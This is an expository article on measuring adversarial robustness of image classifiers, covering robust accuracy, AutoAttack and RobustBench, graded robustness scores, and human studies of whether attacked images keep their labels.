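# Measuring graded disagreement between models and people in adversarial robustness evaluation

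## What robust accuracy counts and what it leaves out

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They usually measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test images on which a model gives the reference label (the answer the dataset stores with the image) under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit.

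Robust accuracy is a count of right and wrong answers. If the correct label is "cat", a model that rates "cat" barely more probable than "dog" scores the same as a model that gives "dog" almost no probability. The count also doesn't depend on what people see in the altered picture, because it uses the reference label in place of their judgments. A graded measure of disagreement compares how strongly a model favours each label with how strongly people do.

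### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Finding one is an optimisation problem. The attacker takes an image $x$ with label $y$ and searches for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, write the search in essentially this form:

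$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which rises as the model gives less probability to $y$. The condition under the arg max is the threat model, which limits what the attack may change. It requires the size of the change, $\|\delta\|_p$, to be at most $\epsilon$. In the most common version, $p = \infty$, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value. The attacker may then change every pixel, as long as no value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Image files usually store pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move up to eight steps in either direction. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

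The standard search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random change inside the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would hurt the model more. It then shifts every value one small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats:

$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}), y))\big)$$

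In this formula, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of changes the threat model allows, and proj is the pull-back.

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs this attack during training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put attack and defence into one expression:

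$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters until the worst change found does little harm on average over the data $\mathcal D$. In practice, the trainer attacks each image with a small number of PGD steps (Bartoldson and colleagues use ten, of size 2/255) and trains the model to give the altered image its original label. They estimate that one such training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

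The expression requires only that the label stay $y$ within a small box around each training image. As Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, it does not directly constrain where the boundaries between categories lie outside those boxes.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak, and for years researchers confused the two. Some models have gradients that give PGD no useful direction, a condition known as gradient masking, and they look robust until someone attacks them another way. Hoak and colleagues excluded seven models with a front end that imitates the primary visual cortex because altered or masked gradients prevented a standard attack. They suggested that earlier reports may have overstated the robustness of this family of models.

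The standard attack is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD with different loss functions (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR), one that searches for the smallest change that flips the label (FAB), and one that uses no gradients (Square Attack). A correctly classified image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

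*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the guide to the software behind the public leaderboard of the same name, describes a small run on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model labels 46 correctly (92%) before any attack. A plain PGD attack leaves 29 correct (58%). AutoAttack's first component breaks 19 of the original 46, leaving 27, and its second breaks one more, leaving 26 (52%). The model was the same throughout, so the six-point difference between 58% and 52% comes from the attacks.

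The leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks submitted models by testing them with AutoAttack. To keep the comparison fair, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when the model runs. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. The table compares the leaders, as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and May 2026 for ImageNet, with ordinary models and with an early adversarially trained model from a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, which did much to establish adversarial training.

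| Dataset and limit | Model | Correct before attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR (Swin-L architecture) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

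These leaders score well above the average. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard and 46.69% for the 30 robust ImageNet models at these limits. The robust models were less accurate on clean images than conventionally trained models of the same or a related architecture, by an average of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet.

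The current top score, however, depends on how models are ranked. Bunzel ranks them by AutoAttack result and names a different CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse, at 75.28%. RobustBench also lists the best known robust accuracy, which includes attacks adapted to a particular defence, and by that measure MeanSparse drops to 73.10% and second place. Other models drop further. One built on differential equations falls from 71.28% to 64.20%, and one with an unusual activation function falls from 18.50% to 7.40%.

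On ImageNet, the uncertainty is in the opposite direction, because Croce and colleagues' table of downloadable models omits the best published result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported that a large vision transformer trained on a web-scale dataset beat the earlier record at $p=\infty$ by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. If that record was the 59.56% of a Swin-L model from 2023, the new figure is about 71%.

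Sampling also adds a little noise. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for a Swin-L model loaded through RobustBench, based on a random sample of 1,000 images. RobustBench lists 59.56% for its 2023 Swin-L entry. The standard error of the sampled figure is about 1.5 points, so the gap is not alarming, but it is larger than most gaps between adjacent models at the top of the ranking.

All these scores hold for one threat model only. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, which no attacker had optimised. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, and the three robust ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of corruption, they add, adversarial training does help.)

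### The formula and its two binary steps

For $N$ test images $x_i$ with reference labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i\Big]$$

The term $f_k(x_i+\delta)$ is the model's score for class $k$ on the attacked image, and the arg max picks the class with the highest score. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if that class is the reference label and 0 otherwise. The minimum over $\delta$ means that a single successful change turns the 1 into a 0. Evaluators can't try every allowed change, so they use the ones their attacks find, and the published number is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The figures for MeanSparse and the others could therefore fall after publication, but they could rise only if someone corrected an error.

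The formula discards information at two points, one of which is the reference label $y_i$. Each image has a single reference label, fixed before the attack. A blurry animal that a third of people would call a dog has the same label, "cat", as a sharp portrait of a cat, and the label stays the same even if the attack changes what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that roughly 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images are invalid adversarial images, meaning that people no longer see the labeled category in them.

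The other is the arg max together with the $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ around it. The model produces a score for every class, ten of them on CIFAR-10 and a thousand on ImageNet. Robust accuracy checks only whether the highest-scoring class is $y_i$, and discards the size of that class's lead and everything about the other classes.

### Logits, probabilities and label distributions

What the arg max discards is a list of raw numbers called logits, one per class, which the last layer of the classifier puts out. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little on its own. Only the differences count: adding 5 to every logit changes nothing that matters. To turn logits $z_k$ into probabilities, the softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

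$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1. If there are only two classes and the logit for cat is 0.04 above the logit for dog, softmax gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.49. If it is about 4.6 above, cat gets 0.99. For any number of classes, the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities: $z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}} = \ln(p_{\text{cat}}/p_{\text{dog}})$. Reznik and colleagues use this difference as the strength of a model's preference between two candidate categories. With two classes, a right-or-wrong score keeps only the sign of this difference.

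People's answers can take the same form as a softmax output. If a hundred people each choose a category for one image, the proportions of their answers (say 0.90 cat and 0.10 dog) are the image's label distribution, or soft label. One can subtract a softmax output from a soft label, but the two have different origins. A softmax value comes from a single model and reflects its training. A 10% share for dog could come from ten people who are certain that they see a dog, or from a group in which everyone is unsure and ten choose dog. Also asking people how confident they are helps to tell these cases apart.

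### Three models and one image

In a hypothetical example, an attacked image has the reference label "cat", and 90% of people call it a cat while 10% call it a dog. Three models classify it, with cat and dog as the only options.

| Model | Probability of cat | Credit in robust accuracy | Distance from the human share (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.49 | 0 | 0.41 |

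Robust accuracy gives A and B the same score and C a different one, because A and C fall on opposite sides of the threshold, though only two hundredths of probability separate them. Their distances from the human share are similar, since both models give probabilities close to one half on a picture that most people find fairly clear. B is much nearer to the human share, and nearly half of the whole scale separates it from A.

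B's good showing depends on measuring distance in probabilities. In log ratios, the human preference for cat is $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$, and the models' preferences are 0.04 for A, 4.60 for B and −0.04 for C. Their distances from people are then 2.16, 2.40 and 2.24, so B is the furthest. On this scale B is overconfident, with odds of 99 to 1 where people's are 9 to 1. A and C are close to each other on both scales, but B's rank changes, so anyone reporting a graded score has to state how distance is measured, just as anyone reporting robust accuracy has to state the threat model.

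### Stability, label and degree

People often read robust accuracy as the answer to three different questions: whether the model is stable under attack, whether its label matches the one people give, and whether its outputs favor that label as strongly as people's judgments do.

Stability is whether a model's answer stays the same under attack, so measuring it requires neither people nor a reference label. A program that answered "cat" to every picture would be perfectly stable, but it would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. Robust accuracy combines stability with ordinary correctness, which can be misleading. The leading ImageNet model in the table gets 40.32% of images wrong under attack, but it gets 21.38% wrong without one. More than half of its failures are therefore ordinary mistakes, and the attack accounts for the remaining 18.94 points. For the leading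 CIFAR-10 model, ordinary mistakes account for 6.32 points and the attack for 19.97.

Whether a model's label matches people's depends on what people see in the attacked image. The reference label is a good substitute for their judgment only while the attack leaves the image's content unchanged. If an attack turns a cat into something that most people call a dog, a model that answers "dog" agrees with people but is marked wrong, while one that still answers "cat" is marked correct. Stable predictions don't guarantee agreement with people in other cases either, because adversarial training constrains models so little. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 vision models and found that average scores for similarity to biological vision were at best a weak indicator of robust accuracy.

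Models A and B differ in whether they match people in degree. A model can fail to do so even when its labels agree with people's on every image. Checking the match in degree requires many human judgements of each image, or a confidence rating with each judgement, whereas checking a label match requires only the majority's choice. The probabilities that A, B and C give on the attacked image also don't show how stable the models were under the attack. Model A may have given cat 0.51 before the attack, in which case the attack had no effect, or 0.99, in which case it lost almost all of its margin. Robust accuracy would be 1 in both cases, and telling them apart requires a graded score but no human judgements.

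## Graded robustness scores computed without human judgements

If robust accuracy is too coarse, a finer score computed from the model alone is enough when the evaluator only wants to know how stable the model is. Researchers have proposed several such scores, based on the size of the smallest harmful change, how much confidence the model keeps under attack, the number of changes that succeed, and the spacing of the model's internal features.

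### Distance to the nearest error

The minimum perturbation norm of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes the model give a wrong label. A minimum-norm attack searches for this change without a fixed limit:

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y$$

An image that the model already gets wrong has a minimum norm of zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy in terms of this distance:

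$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[d^*(x_i) > \epsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy $\rho$ at a limit $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest adversarial perturbation has a norm greater than $\epsilon$. Plotting $\rho$ against $\epsilon$ gives a falling curve, and a leaderboard reports one point on it. The area under the whole curve is the mean of these minimum norms, because each image counts towards $\rho$ only while $\epsilon$ is below its own minimum norm.

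Suppose models D and E both classify the same five images correctly. The minimum norms, in units of 1/255, are 3, 3, 5, 5 and 6 for D, and 1, 1, 9, 12 and 15 for E.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Mean minimum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100% | 60% | 0% | 4.4/255 |
| E | 60% | 60% | 60% | 7.6/255 |

At 4/255, the usual ImageNet limit, the models tie. E withstands much larger changes on three of the images, but a change of 1/255 breaks it on the other two. E has the better mean, but someone worried about very small changes would still choose D, so reporting the curve is better than reporting either number alone.

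Real rankings also change with the limit. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit beyond the one RobustBench uses, all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places when the researchers measured size with $p = 2$, the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixel values. They propose a score that compares a model's whole curve with the best robustness any model in the set reaches at each size. This score does not require choosing a limit, but it depends on which other models are in the set.

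Like published robust accuracies, published distances are upper bounds, because an attack may miss the smallest change. Some attacks are also slow. The Carlini–Wagner attack, one of four baselines in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), has to run again for each setting of an internal constant. Averages also depend on which images they include. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the paper on AutoAttack's FAB component, averages only over images that the model first got right and the attack then broke. A model that makes many ordinary mistakes scores better on that average than on one that counts those mistakes as zeros.

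### Confidence on the way to the limit

Minimum norm still rests on right and wrong answers. It marks the point where the label flips and ignores how the model's confidence falls before that. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, grade the fall itself. They take the margin, which is the probability of the reference label minus that of its closest rival, and count any negative margin as zero. For each size of change $z$, they look for the lowest margin an attack can reach, $F(z)$, and average it over all sizes up to the limit:

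$$F(z) = \min_{\|\delta\|_p = z}\ \max\Big(0,\ p_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x+\delta)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{AH}(x) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon} F(z)\,dz$$

The adversarial hypervolume of an image equals 1 if the model stays fully confident in the right label up to the largest change allowed, and 0 if even the smallest change fools it. To compute it, Guo and colleagues attack each image with changes of ten evenly spaced sizes, add up the results, and average over the test set.

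The score distinguishes between models that robust accuracy does not. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for $p = 2$ and a limit of 0.5.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues' training | 76.28% | 0.725 |
| ResNet-18, an earlier RobustBench model | 76.34% | 0.589 |
| ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues' training without synthetic images | 63.74% | 0.729 |
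| WideResNet-28-10, the highest robust accuracy they report | 83.84% | 0.614 |

Guo and colleagues' model has almost the same robust accuracy as the earlier ResNet-18, but the two models' hypervolumes differ by 0.136. Over ten random seeds, the accuracies remained indistinguishable and the hypervolume gap persisted. They recommend hypervolume as a second criterion when accuracies tie.

Hypervolume can be misleading when used alone. Training without synthetic images lowered robust accuracy by 12.5 points but slightly raised the hypervolume. The difference was larger at $p = \infty$, where accuracy fell from 54.70% to 40.84% and hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. Guo and colleagues attribute this to over-confidence, which is plausible because a model can become more confident without becoming more stable. For example, if a two-class model's logits differ by 1, its probabilities are 0.73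 and 0.27 and its margin is 0.46. Doubling every logit raises the margin to 0.76, which increases the hypervolume but leaves the predicted labels, robust accuracy and minimum norm unchanged.

Guo and colleagues' ImageNet results also deserve some suspicion, because they report 26.98% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, while RobustBench lists 0.00% for ordinary training. The most likely explanation is that their 20-step attack was too weak in this setting, and a weak attack also inflates hypervolume. The ordinarily trained model's hypervolume (0.309) is almost the same as that of an adversarially trained model with the same architecture (0.310).

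### How many changes succeed

In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) argue for adversarial sparsity, a score of how hard it is to find a harmful change when the attacker may search only part of the allowed set. Their example is a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be zero, because the attacker needs only one success.

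For $p = 2$, all changes of exactly size $\epsilon$ form a sphere around the image. Olivier and Raj pick a random direction $u$ and allow the attack to use only changes within an angle $\alpha$ of it. They find the smallest angle at which the attack succeeds by repeated halving, and average over 100 random directions:

$$\mathrm{AS}(x) = \mathbb E_u\Big[\min\{\alpha : \text{some successful } \delta \text{ lies within angle } \alpha \text{ of } u\}\Big]$$

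For $p = \infty$, they start by randomly moving each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by the full $\epsilon$. They then free the values in random order for the attack to reset, and count how many must be freed before it succeeds. In both versions, a higher number means that harmful changes are rarer. They compute sparsity only on images where the model fails, since the attack cannot succeed on an image with no harmful change.

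An undefended ResNet-18 had sparsity scores of 0.180 radians (about 10 degrees) and 56.8 pixel values, while the models with strong adversarial training all scored above 0.5 radians and above 200 values. Sparsity and robust accuracy therefore both separate the strongly defended models from the undefended one, but they rank the defended models differently. At $p = \infty$, a ResNet-18 trained with an early style of adversarial training had 47.19% robust accuracy and a sparsity of 277, while a much larger and newer network had 65.83% and 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training first fixes the images that had few harmful changes left, which removes them from the sparsity average and leaves the harder ones. The two sparsity figures therefore describe different sets of images, and they don't show that the older model is more robust on any particular image.

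Sparsity is more useful for defences that strong attacks have broken completely. Olivier and Raj tested several defences that clean up an image before the model classifies it, all with a robust accuracy of 0%. At $p = 2$, none raised sparsity above the undefended 0.180. At $p = \infty$, JPEG compression raised it from 56.8 to 80.9 and spatial smoothing raised it to 77.7, so these two block some harmful changes. Guo and colleagues tested the same two defences on a different network, and both made it less robust as measured by hypervolume at $p = \infty$, with JPEG compression reducing the score from 0.061 to almost zero. Sparsity and hypervolume can therefore give opposite results for the same kind of defence, because sparsity measures how rare the harmful changes are and hypervolume measures how much confidence remains under the worst of them.

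The link between sparsity and the number of harmful changes holds only if those changes are scattered evenly. Olivier and Raj give a counterexample in which a change succeeds whenever it raises one particular pixel value. Half of all allowed changes do this, so half of the random starting points succeed at once. The rest succeed only once the attack can alter that value, which takes about 1,536 steps on average. The expected sparsity is therefore about 768, nearly three times the highest score in their comparison, even though half of all allowed changes would defeat the model.

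### Predicting robustness from clean images

All three scores require many attacks per image. *RDI* (2025) proposes a shortcut, the Robustness Difference Index, which requires none. It uses the feature vector, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image near the end of its processing. The calculation groups unaltered test images by the label the model gives them and finds the centre of each group. The within-class distance, IntraD, is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its group. The between-class distance, InterD, is the average distance from the group centres to their common centre. The index combines them:

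$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD} - \mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\ \mathrm{IntraD})}$$

The index runs from −1 to 1. If the group centres lie 6 units from the common centre and images lie 2 units from their own group's centre, the index is $(6-2)/6 \approx 0.67$. The reasoning is that tight, widely separated groups leave most images far from any class boundary, so an attacker has to change them more.

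According to the paper, the index tracks attack success rate (the complement of robust accuracy) more closely than ROBY, an earlier score of the same type, and takes on average a thirtieth of the computing time of a PGD evaluation. That makes it attractive for screening many models. It only predicts robustness, though, and it measures distance between features rather than pixels. Even when a network's groups are far apart, a tiny change to a picture can move it from one group to another. The comparison attacks were also mild. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.025, a quarter of the stated limit of 0.1. The correlation with success under that attack may not hold for AutoAttack.

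### The fixed label in every formula

None of these four scores uses people's answers, so they would not change if people judged the images differently. Minimum norm measures distance from an error, hypervolume measures confidence in one label, and sparsity measures how much of the allowed set leaves that label unchanged. The label is the reference label or, for RDI, the model's own prediction.

Two photographs might both have the reference label "cat", although 95% of people call the sharp one a cat and only 55% call the blurred one a cat. A model might give "cat" a probability of 0.95 on each, and its confidence might fall in the same way under attack, with a minimum norm of 6/255 for both. The two images would then contribute equally to the mean minimum norm and to the hypervolume, even though the model's original probability matches the human share on the sharp photograph and exceeds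 it by 0.40 on the blurred one.

A larger distance or margin also always improves these scores, whereas the level of confidence that would match people's answers differs from image to image. Training that made the model even surer of the blurred cat would raise its hypervolume but take it further from the human answers. Refining how the scores measure distance, volume or confidence therefore cannot make them measure disagreement with people.

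### Perturbations and the pixels people use

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) measure how large a change must be to fool a model, and use human data to check whether the change falls on the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object. They argue that an attack that has to distort a monkey's face is likely to affect people as well as the model, while one that alters the background is not.

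Researchers tested 283 networks, including 127 convolutional networks and 123 vision transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different category. For every picture and network, they ran a short PGD attack with $p = 2$ and searched for the smallest limit on the change at which the attack succeeded. A network's perturbation tolerance, a minimum-norm score, is the average size of these changes. They then compared the changes with maps from ClickMe, in which participants highlighted the parts of each object that matter for recognising it, such as animals' faces or car wheels. A network's adversarial alignment is the rank correlation between the map and the change, averaged over pictures. It is positive when the attack concentrates on the parts people marked.

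Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy took larger changes to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70 across networks), but those changes fell less on the parts of the image people use (−0.53). The most accurate network, a large transformer from the EVA family, had 89.57% accuracy and an alignment of −0.15, so attacks on it tended to fall outside the marked regions. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

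Part of this pattern may arise because the large models at the top of the accuracy range were transformers, which were on average more tolerant and less aligned than convolutional networks. Input size may also contribute, because straight-line distance grows with the number of pixels. The same shift per pixel gives a distance 1.5 times as large on a 336-by-336 picture, the size the EVA model takes, as on the common 224-by-224. The tolerances are also loose upper bounds because the attack took only three steps, although Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger attack on a smaller sample.

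Some training methods avoided the trade-off. Adversarially trained ResNet-50s were tolerant and moderately aligned but much less accurate. Linsley and colleagues also trained 14 networks with the neural harmonizer, a method that adds a penalty when a network's gradients differ from the ClickMe maps. Attacks on these networks were better aligned than attacks on any others. A harmonized ResNet-50 had a lower tolerance than an adversarially trained one (14.69 against 23.95) but was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. The gain in alignment is partly expected, because PGD builds its changes from the gradients and the harmonizer trains those gradients to resemble the kind of map that the alignment test uses.

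In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a follow-up presented at a 2025 ICLR workshop, Feng, Linsley and colleagues again found that tolerance rose and alignment fell as networks improved on ImageNet. Adversarial training and harmonization both raised tolerance and alignment, but only the harmonized networks kept their ImageNet accuracy.

Agreement about which pixels matter doesn't show that people and the model would agree on the category. The ClickMe maps describe clean pictures, and Linsley and colleagues didn't ask anyone to categorise the attacked ones, so their claim that well-aligned attacks would affect people too is a prediction. The alignment score is also a rank correlation, which ignores the overall size of a change. A change confined to the monkey's face would get the same score if it were a hundred times fainter, too faint for anyone to notice. Even if the change were visible and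 in the right place, people might still see a smudged monkey when the model labels the picture "baboon".

Direct tests of category agreement have been much less encouraging. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, asked people to choose labels for images made to fool networks. Once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. People seldom chose the machine's label even when several networks confidently agreed on it.

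## Checking whether people still see the original label

Robust accuracy assumes that no change allowed by the threat model alters the correct label. Researchers choose a limit, such as 8/255, that they judge small enough to preserve what the picture shows. The assumption seems safe for ordinary networks, because the changes that fool them look like faint noise. Robust models withstand faint noise, so an attack on them has to alter something that matters more to the classification, which may also alter what people see.

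To test whether people still see the original label, the evaluator shows them the attacked images without the reference labels and asks them to choose among the dataset's classes. The same people should label the unattacked versions too, since some photographs never showed their label clearly. The evaluator then needs a rule for deciding from several answers whether an image still shows its label.

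### A human check on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues ran this test on their own best model, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images through a web page, with no time limit, and marked each answer as low or higher confidence. They also labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

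The attack reduced all three people's accuracy, by an average of 25% compared with the clean images and by at least 21% for each person. Based on the published totals, people correctly labelled an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. GPT-4 correctly labelled 1,160, or 44%.

One rater can miss a label that is still recognizable, or guess the right label by luck. If four raters guessed at random among ten classes, at least one would be right 34% of the time and at least two 5% of the time. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the reference label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 of the images are valid and 727 are invalid.

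They describe two kinds of invalid image. In a deceptive image, the model and most of the people make the same wrong choice. About 280 of the invalid images (39%) are deceptive. The published examples include a horse that became a dog, a cat that became a bird and a bird that became a deer. The other invalid images are ambiguous because the attack has smeared or warped the animal or vehicle until people can't tell what it is.

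Removing the invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test set and raises the model's score to 79.49%, or 7,371 correct answers. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how people would do on the whole attacked test set by adding the average person's number of correct answers to the model's 7,371.

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

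Removing invalid images brings the model almost six points closer to a perfect score, but it barely changes the gap between the model and people because it raises both scores. The model reaches 81% of the estimated human accuracy on all the images and 82% on the valid ones.

The human estimate matches a prediction by Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted curves to the results of many training runs and extrapolated that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training images. They read the match as a sign that invalid images cause the plateau. The match is suggestive, but both numbers are rough, and the human estimate comes from attacks on a single model.

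### How far to trust the 10%

The three people were on the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. The web page also showed them their running score, so they could learn from their mistakes. Outsiders might well have recognised fewer of the images. Three people are also too few to estimate what share of the public would call a given picture a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number and put some of the images into an online quiz so that others could add answers.

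The rule is lenient. An image counts as valid even if two people confidently see a dog and only the third confidently sees the horse in the reference label. The table shows the effect of this. On the 1,902 valid images that the model got wrong, the average person was right only about 83% of the time. Under a stricter rule, such as requiring most people to choose the reference label, more than 727 images would have counted as invalid. GPT-4 also votes, and its vote plus that of one unsure person is enough to make an image valid. GPT-4's vote is evidence that some trace of the label remains in the pixels, but not that people see it.

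Bartoldson and colleagues call the 90.46% estimate an upper bound because it assumes that people are right on all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. Nobody checked those images. If people got 3% of them wrong, the estimate would fall to about 88.3%. If the same 3% were invalid and dropped, the model's corrected score would fall from 79.49% to about 79.0%. Neither change is large, so the finding that roughly a tenth of the test set can lose its label would still hold with an error of that size.

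Bartoldson and colleagues say that their 90.46% figure only indicates how often the correct class remains visible. It is not a robust accuracy for people, because AutoAttack optimised each change against the model. An attacker who could optimise against people might mislead them far more often.

For the same reason, the list of 727 applies to only one model. AutoAttack would change the same photograph differently for another model, and people might still see its original label. Removing these 727 photographs from the benchmark for every model would drop some images that are valid for other models and keep some that aren't. To correct a new model's score, an evaluator has to collect new human answers on the images that the attack produces for that model.

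### When people's answer changes and the model's does not

Bartoldson and colleagues could only find invalid images among the model's failures. An allowed change can also turn a picture into something else while the model keeps its old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a picture an invariance adversarial example, and they call the familiar kind a sensitivity adversarial example. Their definitions use a labelling oracle $\mathcal O$, which gives every image the label people would give it, or the symbol $\bot$ if people would give it none. For an image $x$ that the model $f$ labels correctly and an altered version $x^*$ within $\epsilon$ of it:

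- sensitivity: $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, on the assumption that $\mathcal O(x^*) = \mathcal O(x)$;
- invariance: $f(x^*) = f(x)$, although $\mathcal O(x^*) \neq \mathcal O(x)$ and $\mathcal O(x^*) \neq \bot$.

Robust accuracy tracks agreement with people only while their answer stays the same:

| People's answer | Model's answer | Credit in robust accuracy | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | 1 | Yes |
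| Stays | Changes | 0 | No |
| Changes | Stays | 1 | No |
| Changes | Changes to the same new label | 0 | Yes |

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of $\epsilon$ avoids both kinds of example. For example, altering 20 well-chosen pixels might turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while thickening its strokes might alter 60 pixels and leave it a 3. If a model is stable only for changes of fewer than 20 pixels, an attacker may be able to fool it with the thicker 3, but if it is stable for changes of up to 60 pixels, it must call the 5 a 3. The problem arises because counting changed pixels puts the 5 closer to the original than the thicker 3 is.

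A better measure of distance would solve the problem in principle, but it would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by looking up the nearest labelled one.

They tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which models were robust to large changes. Their attack does not use a model. For each digit, it slightly shifts and rotates images of other digits to find the one closest to the original in pixel values. It then moves the original towards that image as far as the threat model allows. In the version that limits the number of altered pixels, it also groups the differences into clusters and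 applies only some of them, to keep the change small. One of the researchers made further examples by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The attack on an image counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Allowed change | Made by | People agreed on a new label |
|---|---|---|
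| None | – | 0% |
| A small number of pixels (26 on average in successes) | Algorithm | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 of its range | Algorithm | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 of its range | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 of its range | Algorithm | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 of its range | Hand | 88% |

Every rater gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digit images, and over 90% agreed on the other two, which shows that the raters weren't simply careless.

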